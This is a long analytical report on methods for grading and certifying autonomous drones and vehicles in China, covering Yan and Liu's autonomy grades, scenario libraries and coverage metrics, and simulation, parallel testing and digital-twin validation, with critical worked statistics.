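The dot means multiplying matching weights and adding up the products. After rescaling so that the shares add up to 1, the experts' weights get 23% and the data's weights get 77%. The data get more because, when both shares are positive, these equations always give the larger share to the more uneven list, whether or not that list is the better guide to what matters in combat. In the final weights, the ability to train counts for 8.8% and tactical decision-making for 3.1%.

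The data weights also depend on which drones are compared. Replacing one of the three with another model would change the weights, so the other two could receive different totals even if their designs stayed the same. This makes the weights awkward to use for certification, which needs a fixed requirement.

### From marks to a grade

Fifteen specialists in unmanned combat then mark a drone out of 100 on each indicator. Yan and Liu capture the disagreement between them with a cloud model, which describes a set of marks with three numbers. The expectation (Ex) is the centre, the entropy (En) is the spread around it, and the hyper-entropy (He) is the uncertainty about that spread. This entropy is different from the H used for the weights.

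For the marks on one indicator, Ex is the average. The other two are:

En = √(π/2) × the average distance of the marks from Ex

He = √|S² − En²|, where S² is the variance of the marks

The method merges the 19 clouds into one for the whole drone. It averages Ex using the combined weights, and averages En and He using the squares of those weights. Each grade also has a cloud, calculated from the lower and upper ends of its score band:

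Ex = (lower + upper)/2

En = (upper − lower)/(2√(2 ln 2))

He = En/10

Grade III, for example, has the cloud (62.5, 10.617, 1.06).

The last step compares the drone's cloud with each grade's cloud. A computer draws a random spread from a normal distribution with mean En and standard deviation He, and then draws a random score x from a normal distribution with mean Ex and that spread. It works out how well x fits grade i:

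μ = exp[−(x − Exᵢ)² / (2Enᵢ²)]

It repeats this many times and averages the results. The drone receives the grade with the highest average.

| Drone | Maximum take-off weight | Missiles | Cloud (Ex, En, He) | Fit with grades I, II, III | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAV1 | 5,670 kg | 8 | 63.0, 2.70, 0.94 | 0, 0.07, 0.96 | III |
| UAV2 | 1,633 kg | 4 | 31.8, 4.16, 0.51 | 0.21, 0.82, 0.02 | II |
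| UAV3 | 1,020 kg | 2 | 18.9, 3.19, 1.72 | 0.76, 0.23, 0.01 | I |

The paper does not name the three drones. Two other methods, grey relational analysis and a Bayesian network, gave the same grades, which Yan and Liu take as support for their results. This is weak evidence, because the drones are so different that almost any sensible method would rank them in this order. The weighting was not tested either. The experts' average marks for UAV1 run from 55.6 on target detection to 72.4 on data links, all within the band for Grade III, so any set of weights would have given the same grade.

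Yan and Liu also did not report any flight tests. The data behind the weights came from formulas applied to the drones' specifications, methods in earlier studies, additional marks from experts and a laboratory flight simulator. The paper demonstrates how to calculate a grade, and its grades reflect what specialists believe about a drone.

Early American projects relied more on what a vehicle did. Li and colleagues describe a 1995 trip across North America by NavLab 5, a Carnegie Mellon University vehicle that drove itself for 2,797 of 2,840 miles, or 98.5%. That figure needs interpretation because people still worked the brake and throttle. But another team could repeat the drive and check the mileage, while an expert's score for tactical decision-making is harder to verify.

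### Other Chinese proposals

Reviews from two other Chinese institutions describe grading as unfinished work. *Review of UAV Autonomous Grade Evaluation* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a conference paper from Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, compares Chinese and foreign methods by what they assess and whose needs they serve. It presents grading autonomy as a new problem within assessing combat effectiveness, and discusses how hard it is to develop the indicators and the methods for scoring them.

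In *Overview of Development of Autonomous Evaluation Architecture for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, Liu, Dou and Wang (2024) of the Shenyang Aircraft Design and Research Institute review foreign evaluation methods and recommend a framework suited to China's plans for autonomous air combat. They want it to cover every phase of combat and to reflect the views of both "engineers" and "combatants". An engineer might, for example, give high marks to a drone that replans its route in a second, while a pilot flying beside it might mark it down because he can't tell where it will go next.

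*Construction of Intelligent Equipment Capability Evaluation System* (Peng, Ni and colleagues, 2025), published in a Chinese journal on unmanned undersea systems, proposes a framework for intelligent equipment in general, not just drones. The framework has six modules: safety, survival, performance, effectiveness, support and integration. It separates performance from effectiveness, much as China's approval process separates the performance test from the operational test. It also has a separate safety module, whereas Yan and Liu's safety group is mainly about keeping the drone working when parts fail or an enemy interferes. Peng and colleagues classify the analytic hierarchy process and expert scoring as subjective methods.

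All of these are proposals by researchers, and Yan and Liu do not present their five grades as a national military standard. It is unclear from the papers whether the PLA has an official grading scale, though one could be among the GJB standards that are not public. The American work moved some way towards formal standards. Huang and colleagues report that ALFUS's terms had begun to enter ASTM International standards by 2007. Huang writes in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework Volume I* that the ALFUS group later formed a performance-measures subcommittee of the Society of Automotive Engineers.

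### What a grade leaves out

An average can hide a dangerous weakness. Suppose the experts gave UAV1 zero on both safety indicators because it could neither monitor its own faults nor resist jamming and deception. Under the paper's weights, its total would fall from 63.0 to 56.0, but it would still be Grade III. If it also scored zero on target detection, its total would fall to 52.8 and its grade would not change. Such a drone would be unsafe to arm because it could not find its target or notice that an enemy was feeding it a false position.

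Huang and colleagues saw this problem in their own framework. A vehicle with poor perception may be unable to support complex tactical behaviour, so they suggested sometimes using the lower of the two scores instead of the average. A buyer could apply the same idea to Yan and Liu's scheme by setting a minimum score for each indicator, so that UAV1, which scored zero on two indicators, would fail whatever its total.

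For quick estimates in an emergency, Yan and Liu also recommend using only the six indicators that fit the overall result best: situational awareness, perception of the environment, mission planning, tactical decisions, ground attack and teamwork with people. This shortcut makes the problem worse because it leaves out both safety indicators.

The choice of weights can determine the grade of a drone with uneven abilities. Suppose a drone scores 80 on all four learning indicators and 44 on everything else. Under the combined weights, which give the learning group 24%, it totals 52.7 and reaches Grade III. Under the experts' weights alone, which give that group 14%, it totals 49.1 and is placed in Grade II. The marks are also subjective, so a different panel could produce a different grade. The cloud model would show how far the panel's members disagreed, but not whether they were right.

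A drone also earns marks in the learning group for being able to learn in service, which can make it harder to certify because it raises the same problem as retraining.

The grade measures capability, and a capable system can still be unsafe. Grade III means that a drone can replan its route and avoid some threats. It does not show how often the drone mistakes a tractor for a tank or how quickly it obeys an order to stop. Huang and colleagues suggested that risk grows with the gap between what a mission requires and what a system can do, and warned that some risk may remain even when the system meets every requirement. They said the link between autonomy and safety needed more study.

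Human control is another gap. ALFUS measures independence from people on a separate axis, which shows how much a system leaves to its operator. Yan and Liu's definitions of the five grades have no column for the operator's role. Two of the 19 indicators, understanding of instructions and teamwork with people, relate to human control, but neither would show that a person can overrule the drone in time. The paper includes the principle that people keep the final decision, but this principle does not affect the score.

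A single grade also gives little information about the conditions in which it holds. Grade III requires a drone to perceive a "complex environment", without specifying the weather, terrain or enemy. A drone whose recogniser was trained mostly on images of desert might qualify for Grade III there but only Grade II in snow. To find out where a grade applies, testers have to define the conditions and test the drone in each.

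## Scenario libraries and how much they cover

Testers can define those conditions in a scenario library, an organised collection of test situations described by parameters they can vary. China's published standards and research on self-driving cars show how engineers build and use such a library.

### Building a library from traffic recordings

Zheng, Song and Lu, who work for a Beijing company specialising in connected and autonomous vehicles, propose guidelines for building a city-wide scenario library in *Research on Autonomous Driving Scenarios Library Based on Real Traffic Data* (2024). They first specify which elements a scene must describe and in what format. They then search traffic recordings for useful situations, label these automatically and remove protected data. Finally, they rate the risk of the real scenes and convert abnormal events into a standard form.

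When a recording shows one car cutting in front of another, engineers can describe the event by the two cars' speeds, the gap between them and how fast the car cutting in moves sideways. A range for each parameter gives a "logical" scenario, and one value from each range gives a "concrete" scenario that a team can run. If the test car is travelling at 20 metres per second and the other car cuts in 20 metres ahead at 15 metres per second, they will collide in four seconds unless one of them reacts. With a gap of 10 metres, they will collide in two. Testers can rank the concrete scenarios by this time to collision, or by how often each occurs in the recordings. They then run the ones they choose and score the system, for example by whether it crashed and how close it came to crashing.

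Recordings contain few rare events, so engineers also write scenarios. In *Simulation Test Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving Based on Large Language Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) say that editing scenarios by hand is expensive and limits how many elements a scene can combine. They trained a language model to write scenarios in a structured language, which another program converts into simulator files. *Text2Scenario* (Cai, Bai and colleagues, 2026) also generates driving scenarios from text. These methods can enlarge a library quickly, but a valid file may still describe traffic that would never occur. The number of scenarios is also a poor measure of a library's coverage, since thousands of them may be small variations on the same junction.

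### China's rules for self-driving cars

In the summer of 2026 China published its first mandatory safety standard for automated driving systems, GB 44721-2026. According to Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026), the standard takes effect on 1 July 2027 and applies to vehicles with Level 3 and Level 4 systems, except for automated parking. Cars at both levels drive themselves under set conditions, but only a Level 3 car needs a person ready to take over under those conditions. Manufacturers must run simulations, field tests and road tests during development.

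Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) reports that a system must be at least as safe as a competent and attentive human driver. Assessors will examine the manufacturer's safety arrangements and documents, and a third-party organisation will run confirmatory tests on tracks, on roads and in simulation. The authorities gave two Level 3 models conditional approval in 2025 without this standard, according to Cheng's *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

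Several voluntary standards cover the scenarios themselves. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide compiled with language models, lists GB/T 46896-2025 for vocabulary and GB/T 46958-2025 for evaluating safety with scenarios. Both adapt international standards from 2022. Science and Technology Daily's *China Leads World in Autonomous Car Testing* (2025) reports that China also led the development of a newer international standard on test scenarios, released in July 2025.

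These testers can draw pass criteria from traffic law. The China Road Traffic Safety Association's *Requirement and method of simulation test for compliance with traffic rules* (2025) is a voluntary standard for testing in simulation whether a car obeys traffic rules. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, a draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law published in August 2026 would require a car to pass such a test before its manufacturer could get production approval.

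For road trials, local governments have their own procedures. Xiamen's *厦门市智能网联汽车道路测试、示范应用、示范运营实施细则* (2026), a draft, is based on national trial rules from 2021.

### Eighteen scenarios, one run each

A voluntary standard from CIVEE, a Guangzhou industry association, shows how small an actual test can be. *Technical Specification for Road Testing and Demonstration Application of Driverless Equipment* (2025) covers driverless vehicles that deliver goods, clean streets, sell things or patrol. It has 18 scenarios, one of which applies only to vehicles that must pass through barrier gates. A vehicle attempts each scenario once, and any failure ends the test.

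In one scenario, the vehicle drives at its top design speed towards a crossing point. A pedestrian steps out from the left when the time to collision first falls to between 3.5 and 4.5 seconds, and crosses at 5 to 6.5 km/h. The vehicle must slow down and let the pedestrian cross safely. In another scenario, the vehicle approaches a manhole cover, metal plate or speed bump standing 10 to 30 millimetres above the road. It fails if it mistakes the object for an obstacle and stops. Testers also take control remotely, steer and brake the vehicle, and then return it to automatic driving.

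These runs show that the vehicle has the required abilities, but they are weak evidence of reliability. A vehicle that fails 1% of the time in every scenario has an 83% chance of passing all 18. If the runs are independent and equally likely to fail, 18 successes show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 15%.

The test conditions are also easy. The road must be flat and dry, with no rain or snow and at least 200 metres of visibility, although vehicles that work at night must be tested at night. The third-party tester may add scenarios to suit the intended route. The Beijing Municipal Administration for Market Regulation's draft *Technical specification for closed test site of intelligent connected vehicle Part 1* includes an annex of methods for testing passenger cars at night and in special weather.

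### Measuring coverage

Coverage is the share of the possible operating conditions that the tests or data have sampled. CICC's *Technical requirements for reliability of complex intelligent systems* (2025), a voluntary standard from the Chinese Institute of Command and Control, includes a way to calculate it. The standard, numbered T/CICC 35012-2025, divides the range of each parameter into intervals, which together divide the whole space of conditions into cells:

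Coverage = (cells that contain data ÷ all cells) × 100%

With two parameters, the cells are squares on a grid, and with more, they are higher-dimensional boxes. The standard calls them hypercubes.

Suppose testers describe images for a drone's target recogniser by eight parameters: distance, viewing angle, light, weather, background, type of target, its speed and how much of it is hidden. With five values for each, there are 5⁸, or 390,625, combinations. 10,000 runs can cover at most 2.56% of these, and only if every run uses a different combination. If testers chose combinations at random, they would need about 900,000 runs to cover 90%.

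The result depends heavily on how finely the testers divide each parameter.

| Values per parameter | Cells | Highest coverage with 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 256 | 100% |
| 5 | 390,625 | 2.56% |
| 10 | 100,000,000 | 0.01% |

A contractor could therefore raise its coverage from 2.56% to 100% by using coarser intervals, without collecting better data. A coverage figure is useful only if the buyer knows which parameters and intervals were used. Preferably, the buyer should fix both before the contractor starts collecting data.

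The formula also gives every cell the same weight, whether the situation it describes is common or rare, and counts a cell as filled whether it holds one image or a thousand. Some cells describe impossible situations, such as a burnt-out hull moving at 60 km/h, so testers should remove these from the total.

The coverage formula in the CICC standard measures where the data lie, so coverage could be 100% even if a system failed in every cell. The standard sets no minimum coverage. It requires test data to include extreme, complex and boundary conditions, but only recommends a scenario library and a measure of coverage.

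### Covering every pair of values

Testers who can't fill all the cells can use pairwise testing, in which every value of each parameter appears at least once with every value of every other parameter. Eight parameters form 28 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, so the tests must cover 700 combinations. Each run covers 28 of them, so at least 25 runs are necessary, and a carefully planned set of 40 is enough. Those 40 runs would fill about 0.01% of the 390,625 cells.

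Pairwise testing works well when one condition or a pair of conditions causes a failure. It may miss a recogniser that fails only when snow, low light and a half-hidden target occur together. Any three parameters have 125 combinations of values, so covering them all would take at least 125 runs, and 40 runs can cover at most 32%. Testers may also miss a failure that lies between their chosen values. And since a pair may appear only once, one successful run is little evidence of how often the system would fail under those conditions.

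*Full Coverage Testing Method for Automated Driving System in Logical Scenario Parameters Space* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes another way to choose runs. The method scores each possible test case by how well it represents the others, taking into account how often the situation occurs in natural driving and how dangerous it is. An algorithm then looks for a set of cases that represents the whole space. One aim is to help independent testers treat different cars fairly without losing coverage.

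Min and colleagues tested the method on scenarios in which a car cuts in, and report coverage of 100%, against 86.5% for combinatorial testing (which includes pairwise testing) and 84.3% for random sampling. Their error in locating the boundary between passing and failing was 0.08, against 0.14 and 0.19 for the other methods. The boundary result is more useful to a tester because it describes what the car can do. The 100% figure applies to one type of scenario and depends on treating each test case as representative of its neighbours, so it can't be compared with a figure from the CICC formula. That assumption is riskier for a learned component, which can succeed at two points and fail between them.

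### Finding rare failures

Importance sampling makes rare conditions common in the test and then corrects for this in the calculation. If fᵢ is 1 when run i fails and 0 when it succeeds, the estimate from n runs is:

Failure rate = (1/n) × Σᵢ fᵢ × pᵢ/qᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of the scene in real use and qᵢ is its probability in the test. Suppose that low sun directly behind the target occurs in 1 of every 10,000 scenes and makes the recogniser fail half the time. With ordinary sampling, testers would see one such failure in 20,000 runs on average. If they put low sun into one run in ten, 1,000 runs would include about 100 such scenes and 50 failures. Each failure has a weight of pᵢ/qᵢ = 0.0001/0.1, or 0.001. If there are no other failures, the estimated rate is 50 × 0.001/1,000, which is 1 in 20,000.

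The testers get the right answer with far fewer runs, but they have to know that low sun might be a problem and how often it occurs. CICC suggests using past data, simulation and experts to identify rare events, and reporting the results for those events separately from the overall score.

Testers can search for failures without knowing how often each scenario occurs in real use. They start with a scenario that the system only just passed and change it in whatever direction makes the result worse. They might shorten the gap in front of a car, then slow down the vehicle cutting in, until the car crashes. Xiong, Feng and colleagues (2025) include adversarial generation, which uses the same idea, in their review of learned methods for generating traffic scenarios. If 40 of 100 runs in such a search fail, that does not mean the failure rate in use is 40%, because the testers chose scenarios likely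 to cause failures. The results are better suited to repairing a system than to estimating its reliability. Even a long search that finds no failures does not prove that the system has none.

### What changes for a combat vehicle

Some military vehicles could use civilian scenarios with few changes. A driverless supply vehicle on a base meets pedestrians, parked trucks and barrier gates, so most of the Guangzhou tests would suit it. An armed vehicle crossing open country would need a different library.

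Military testing has no traffic rules to define a correct response. In the Guangzhou test, a vehicle must wait at a red light and start within five seconds of the light turning green. When an armed vehicle meets an unidentified truck on a dirt track, the right response depends on its orders, the law and what its commander knows. Testers would have to decide the right response for every scenario before they could score the vehicle.

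An enemy also changes how often situations occur, because it will make wider use of any camouflage pattern that defeats a recogniser. Testers therefore can't reliably estimate these frequencies, which are p in the importance-sampling formula, and should report the result for each enemy tactic separately.

Combat data are scarce, as many of the writers in Bresnick's sample complained. Zheng and colleagues could begin with recordings of city traffic, while the PLA would have to rely more on exercises, foreign wars, simulations and experts. A library built this way may leave out whatever its designers did not imagine, so it could reach 100% coverage of eight parameters and still omit a ninth that determines the outcome of a battle.

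The Guangzhou association publishes the pedestrian's speed, so any manufacturer can practise the test and any outsider can judge whether it is demanding. A military tester would have good reason to keep its scenarios secret, since they could reveal what it knows about an enemy's radar or camouflage. Secrecy also stops contractors from training their systems to pass the scenarios. But a contractor without access may develop its system for the wrong threats, and outsiders can't check what a reported coverage figure includes.

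### Evidence of transfer to the military

The CICC standard is one documented connection between civilian methods and the defence industry. Its drafters include a software testing centre of China's ordnance industry, two institutes of the state shipbuilding company and an institute of China Electronics Technology Group. The tools it suggests for testing systems under disturbed conditions include CARLA, an open-source simulator for self-driving cars.

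That does not show that they use CARLA, or any civilian scenario library, to test weapons. The standard covers complex intelligent systems in general, and its drafters also include an electric power institute and an agricultural university. None of the drafting organisations has a PLA name, and the standards it requires readers to apply are all civilian.

CICC's *复杂智能系统环境适应性技术要求* (2025), a companion standard on how systems adapt to their environment, has a more direct military link because it cites three GJB standards, two of which set general requirements for justifying new weapons. These citations do not show that civilian scenarios were carried over to weapons work.

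Similar methods are even weaker evidence of borrowing from car testing, because engineers in many fields divide conditions into parameters and search for failures. In *Reliability Simulation Testing and Verification Technologies for Intelligent Systems*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) describe modelling mission scenarios as a key challenge for intelligent systems, which suggests that they do not think they can simply import an existing solution.

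Shared institutions can mislead in the same way. Beihang University in Beijing lists Text2Scenario among its research and is the first drafter named in the CICC reliability standard, but the standard doesn't name any of the paper's authors as drafters.

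## Simulation, parallel testing and digital twins

No test range can host the hundreds of thousands of combinations in a large scenario library, so testers would have to run most of them in simulation. To show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, they would need 2,995 trials without a failure, which would take about two years at four live missions a day. If a mission lasts ten minutes, computers running 1,000 simulated missions at a time would finish in half an hour, and testers could repeat the whole set after every retraining. Mcity, the University of Michigan's test centre for self-driving vehicles, estimates that real cars would have to drive hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles to encounter rare dangers repeatedly. It claims that virtual vehicles trained to make dangerous manoeuvres can cut the test miles by 99.99%.

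Simulation is also safer and easier to keep secret than live testing. Testers can check whether an armed vehicle would fire on an ambulance without putting anyone at risk. Foreign satellites may photograph a live trial of a new drone, and foreign receivers may pick up its signals, but a simulated trial takes place indoors. The simulated enemy can also use weapons that China could never obtain for its test ranges. But these advantages help certification only if a weapon that succeeds in the simulator would probably succeed in the field too.

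### From pure software to live trials

A simulator for a drone with a learned target recogniser needs models of the terrain, light, camera, aircraft and enemy. At each step, the program generates the image the camera would see, passes it to the recogniser and moves the drone according to the resulting decision. *How Simulation Helps Autonomous Driving* (2023), a survey, uses the term "reality gap" for the differences between simulated and real worlds, such as in lighting, textures, vehicle dynamics and the behaviour of other road users.

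Engineers can narrow this gap by replacing the models with real parts in stages. The names below are common in the car industry, and the car-industry website 42HOW lists the first four as types of simulation test.

| Stage | What is real | What is simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Model in the loop | Nothing yet: a model represents the control logic | Everything |
| Software in the loop | The program code | The onboard computer, vehicle and surroundings |
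| Hardware in the loop | The code and the onboard computer | The vehicle and surroundings |
| Vehicle in the loop | The whole vehicle | Most of the surroundings |
| Closed-course test | The vehicle and a staged site | Usually nothing, though dummies may replace people |

Some Chinese carmakers already have equipment for the later stages. dSPACE, a supplier of simulation equipment, describes a rig it helped build for FAW Hongqi. A real car runs on rollers while two devices send it artificial radar echoes and a third imitates satellite navigation signals. The car's camera looks at a monitor, so the recogniser is still tested on computer-generated images.

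Engineers can also send virtual traffic to a real car on a track, so they can test how it responds to an impending collision without a real crash. IEEE Spectrum's *Self-Driving Cars Learn About Road Hazards Through Augmented Reality* gives examples of real effects that a staged site may lack. A tree's shadow can confuse a car's sensors, and a radar reflection from a manhole cover can look like a truck. A simulator will also lack these effects unless someone has thought to model them.

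Mixed tests can be much faster than traditional ones. Lu and Wang (2026), in *Traffic Safety Test System Gets Smart*, report that a system from Zhao Xiangmo's team at Chang'an University takes three days to run dangerous-scenario tests that used to take half a year, though this speed does not show that the two kinds of test give the same results. *VP-AutoTest* (2025) presents another platform for self-driving cars, which combines more than ten types of virtual and physical elements, including vehicles, pedestrians and roadside equipment.

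Military testers instead classify tests by whether the people and the equipment are real or simulated. In a live test, real people operate real equipment. In a virtual test, real people operate simulated equipment. In a constructive test, both are simulated. A mixed test could include a live drone on a range, a pilot in a ground simulator and a computer-generated air defence.

Autonomous weapons do not fit these categories neatly, because software takes over much of the operator's role. Simulation suits them better than crewed weapons in one respect, because the same code can fly a real drone or a simulated one and nobody has to model the pilot. But the simulator must reproduce all the sensor data the software receives.

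### Fei-Yue Wang's parallel systems

In 2004, Fei-Yue Wang of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation proposed that an artificial system should keep running beside the real one, whereas an ordinary simulation can end once its results are reported. *Parallel Control* (Wang, 2013) describes the three parts of his approach: an artificial system that models the real one, computational experiments that analyse and evaluate what could happen, and parallel execution, which uses the interaction between the two systems to control and manage the real one. A feedback controller continually corrects itself using measurements, and Wang presents his approach as an extension of feedback control to systems too complex for the usual equations.

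Parallel testing applies this to trials: a real system and an artificial counterpart run together and correct each other. Suppose a simulator assumes that a driverless vehicle brakes at 8 metres per second squared. From a speed v of 20 metres per second, its stopping distance at deceleration a would be:

d = v²/(2a) = 400/16 = 25 metres

On the track, the vehicle takes 28 metres to stop. Engineers lower the deceleration in the simulator to about 7.1 m/s² and repeat the earlier runs. A simulated vehicle that braked from the same speed and previously stopped two metres short of a pedestrian now hits him. The engineers then test that situation on the track with a dummy and either improve the brakes or make the software brake earlier.

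A digital twin is narrower than a parallel system because it is a computer model of one particular piece of equipment, kept up to date with data from it. A twin of a drone would record its worn engine and replaced wing, while the artificial half of a parallel system could contain a whole battlefield, including the people on it and events that have never happened. *Research on digital twin for command and control system* (Chen, Lu et al., 2025) dates the concept of a digital twin to 2003 and traces it to product life-cycle management.

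*Parallel testing of vehicle intelligence via virtual-real interaction* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2019) applies the method to self-driving cars. The system takes in driving tasks and data from earlier runs, and uses the results to set more challenging tests. Li and colleagues report that this loop speeds up both the evaluation and the development of autonomous vehicles. This result mainly concerns efficiency, and certification would also need an estimate of how often the car fails in ordinary use. *China's 12-Year Quest of Autonomous Vehicular Intelligence* (2021), by several of the same researchers, describes a related feedback process in a Chinese competition for self-driving cars. The organisers used data from the competitions between 2009 and 2020 to improve both the testing system and the vehicles.

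A later proposal, *An Intelligent Architecture for Cognitive Autonomous Driving Based on Parallel Testing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), extends the loop to training. Its framework is designed to train, test and evaluate a car's ability to understand and reason about a scene. This could produce better cars, but it would make the test weaker evidence for approval. A network trained in a simulator can learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes, for example by taking corners at a speed that only the simulated tyres can handle. If the same simulator then tests the network, the mistake raises its score. An approval authority would want scenarios that the developer had never used, and preferably a second simulator built by another team.

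### Military versions

Chinese military researchers have worked with these ideas for more than a decade. Fei-Yue Wang has listed an affiliation with a research centre for military computational experiments and parallel systems. In *A framework for equipment systems-of-systems effectiveness evaluation using parallel experiments approach*, Cheng, Fan and Zhang (2015), of the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and the Academy of Equipment, propose a way to evaluate many pieces of equipment working together, with a missile-defence system as their case study.

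Several later papers deal with operational tests of space equipment. In *Research on operational test of space equipment under parallel system theory*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021) say that such tests take too long and cost too much, and analyse whether parallel systems could help. In *Digital Application of Equipment System Test and Evaluation Based on Digital Twin*, Dang, Yu and Yang (2024) design a scheme for a satellite that combines digital twins with parallel tests, and use two test scenarios to check whether the satellite's digital model is credible.

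*Parallel Battlefield Test based on ACP Method* comes closest to claiming that parallel testing is already in use. It describes parallel battlefield testing as a "new type of equipment test carried out by our army", but the framework it presents, for space equipment, is a proposal. *Dynamic Testing Architecture of Intelligent Unmanned Systems Based on Parallel Battlefields* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to intelligent equipment with an architecture for testing unmanned systems. These works are good evidence of sustained interest, but they do not show that the PLA has approved a weapon on the results of a parallel test.

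Zhong and colleagues of PLA Unit 63966 in Beijing built a digital platform for an operational test. They divided the test into subsystems and made digital models of the terrain, environment and other elements it needed. To make the equipment model more credible, they used a "model–test–verify" loop, in which engineers build a model, test with it, check the results and correct the model before the next round. They describe the trial case as "a certain tank" in the English abstract but only as "certain equipment" in the Chinese one.

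The platform produced the performance measures the operational test required, and Zhong and colleagues also completed their check of the model. They claim that digital tests save time and cost, though the abstract gives no figures, and that they are more compatible and easier to run. Even a large saving on a tank would be weak evidence of what simulation can do for learned components, because engineers can model a tank's engine and gun with well-understood physics, while a recogniser may react to image details that no engineer thought to model.

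*Research of The Model Driven Equipment Digital Test Methodology* describes obstacles to digital testing in China, including a shortage of test methods, difficulty in passing digital models from one stage of the process to the next, and the requirement that China control its own basic simulation software. Its example is an air battle in AFSIM, a simulation framework developed for the US Air Force. Tang (2024), of PLA Unit 32200, writes in *Reflection on the digital transformation needs of equipment testing and appraisal* that the management and technology for testing single weapons are fairly mature, but that test and appraisal work does not yet meet the needs of the new system.

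### Estimating whether a mission will succeed

A simulator can also deliberately introduce faults and count how many missions still succeed. *Task reliability evaluation method for autonomous intelligent system based on multi-agent approach* (2025), by Yang, Liu and colleagues at the China Institute of Marine Technology and Economy and Harbin Institute of Technology, proposes such a method. It models each component as an "agent" with its own state and rules. One layer of the model tracks information through the system and another tracks faults. The layers are linked, so a damaged processor, for example, could delay recognition and make the system decide too late.

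The failure-mode library lists 18 hardware failures, such as dead sensors, overflowing memory, delayed network messages and actuators that move too early. It also lists seven kinds of software failure, such as late, unstable or missing data. Separate tables specify the effects. For instance, a broken processor removes all computing power, while electromagnetic interference only reduces it.

Yang and colleagues divide a mission into six stages and judge them by 31 indicators in total:

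- Searching for and locating the target has one indicator, the weakening of the returned signal.
- Perception and positioning has eight, which measure errors and processing times.
- Cognition has six, including the share of targets recognised correctly and the share of threats judged correctly.
- Decision has eight, including the error rates for switching modes and choosing behaviour.
- Action has six, for the accuracy and speed of control.
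- Execution has two, the total deviation in movement and the probability that the task succeeds.

The data formats include a threat level for each target and a strike command, so the method covers systems that can attack. The model runs on AnyLogic, a simulation package. Users can follow one mission in detail or run many missions with random faults (Monte Carlo simulation). Yang and colleagues report that the method can estimate the reliability of typical missions and identify the faults that affect it most.

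Such an estimate is reliable only if the simulator's assumptions are accurate. Suppose each of six stages succeeds 98% of the time, independently of the others. The mission then succeeds with a probability of 0.98⁶, or 88.6%, and 10,000 simulated missions would estimate this to within about 0.6 percentage points. If an enemy's camouflage reduces success in the cognition stage to 80%, the mission's probability of success falls to 0.98⁵ × 0.80, or 72.3%. A simulator that still assumes 98% for that stage will keep producing estimates near 88.6%, however many missions it runs.

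The failure-mode library includes poor detection and recognition caused by rain, snow, fog, dust or strong light, but it has no entry for decoys or camouflage. Users could add them, but they would need to know how often each one works. Zhang, Chen and colleagues address a related problem in *Decision reliability analysis framework for intelligent unmanned system-of-systems*, in which the uncertainty of autonomous behaviour can itself make decisions unreliable and cause a task to fail. For example, a drone might choose the wrong target even when all its parts are working.

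Digital twins are easier to check when they predict maintenance needs. *Research on digital twin driven intelligent weaponry support technology* (Fang, Nie and colleagues, 2023) includes a demonstration system for supportability, which is how easily troops can maintain, repair and supply equipment, and also applies the twin to supportability tests. If a twin predicts that a pump will fail within 200 hours, mechanics can soon find out whether it was right. They will also see many pumps, and an enemy has little influence on how a pump wears in peacetime. Few of these conditions apply to a recogniser in combat.

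### Comparing simulated and real results

Validation means checking whether a model matches the real world closely enough for its purpose. Testers run the same scenarios in the simulator and on the range, then compare results such as miss distance, reaction time or the share of targets recognised. They need to set the permitted difference beforehand, because otherwise they could call almost any result close enough.

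Testers also have to validate each part of a simulator. A simulator may give the right miss distance because its radar is better than the real one and its missile is slower, so the two errors cancel out. Against a faster target, they would no longer do so. *Determination method of sample size for digital equipment performance evaluation* (Jia, Pan and Cheng, National University of Defense Technology, 2025) includes a table that assigns an appraisal method and a type of test to the output parameters of each part of the model.

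A small number of live runs can fail to reveal that a simulator is inaccurate. Suppose the simulator predicts that a weapon will miss 5% of the time, but it really misses 15% of the time. Testers fire 20 live shots and reject the simulator only if it gives a probability below 5% of seeing that many misses or more, which requires at least four misses. With a true miss rate of 15%, the chance of three misses or fewer is about 65%, so the simulator would usually pass even though it understates the miss rate by a factor of three.

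*Study on validation resolution of digitized test simulation model validation method* (2025), from the ordnance test centre at Huayin, says that existing methods for validating digital equipment models lack quantitative measures of how well they work. It proposes a new concept, "validation resolution", to address this.

Once a model has passed, testers must decide how much a simulated success is worth. One statistical tool for this is the power prior, which counts earlier data at a discount. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *飞机机翼数字孪生模型验证试验方案设计*, use a modified version to decide how many tests they need to validate a digital twin of an aircraft wing. In its basic form, the weight δ lies between 0 and 1, and the combined failure rate is roughly:

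Failure rate ≈ (live failures + δ × simulated failures) / (live runs + δ × simulated runs)

Suppose a weapon fails in 3 of 100 live runs and in 10 of 10,000 simulated ones.

| Weight of a simulated run (δ) | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% |
| 0.01 | 1.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.36% |
| 1 | 0.13% |

The choice of weight changes the estimate by a factor of more than 20. With a weight of 0.01, 59 live successes and 293,600 simulated ones would count as 2,995 successful trials. A contractor benefits from a higher weight, so the approval authority should set the weight before seeing the results. The live and simulated failure rates in this example differ by a factor of 30, which is a good reason to investigate the simulator before combining the data.

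Validation on ordinary runs can also hide a serious error in rare conditions. Suppose a simulator predicts that a recogniser will be right 95% of the time in both clear air and smoke. In reality, it is right 95.5% of the time in clear air and 40% of the time in smoke. If 1% of the live runs take place in smoke, the real average is:

0.99 × 95.5% + 0.01 × 40% ≈ 94.9%

The prediction and the live average differ by only 0.1 percentage points, so the simulator looks accurate. More simulated runs would not expose the problem, because the error is in the simulator's model of smoke. As with the camouflage pattern, an enemy could make the rare condition common.

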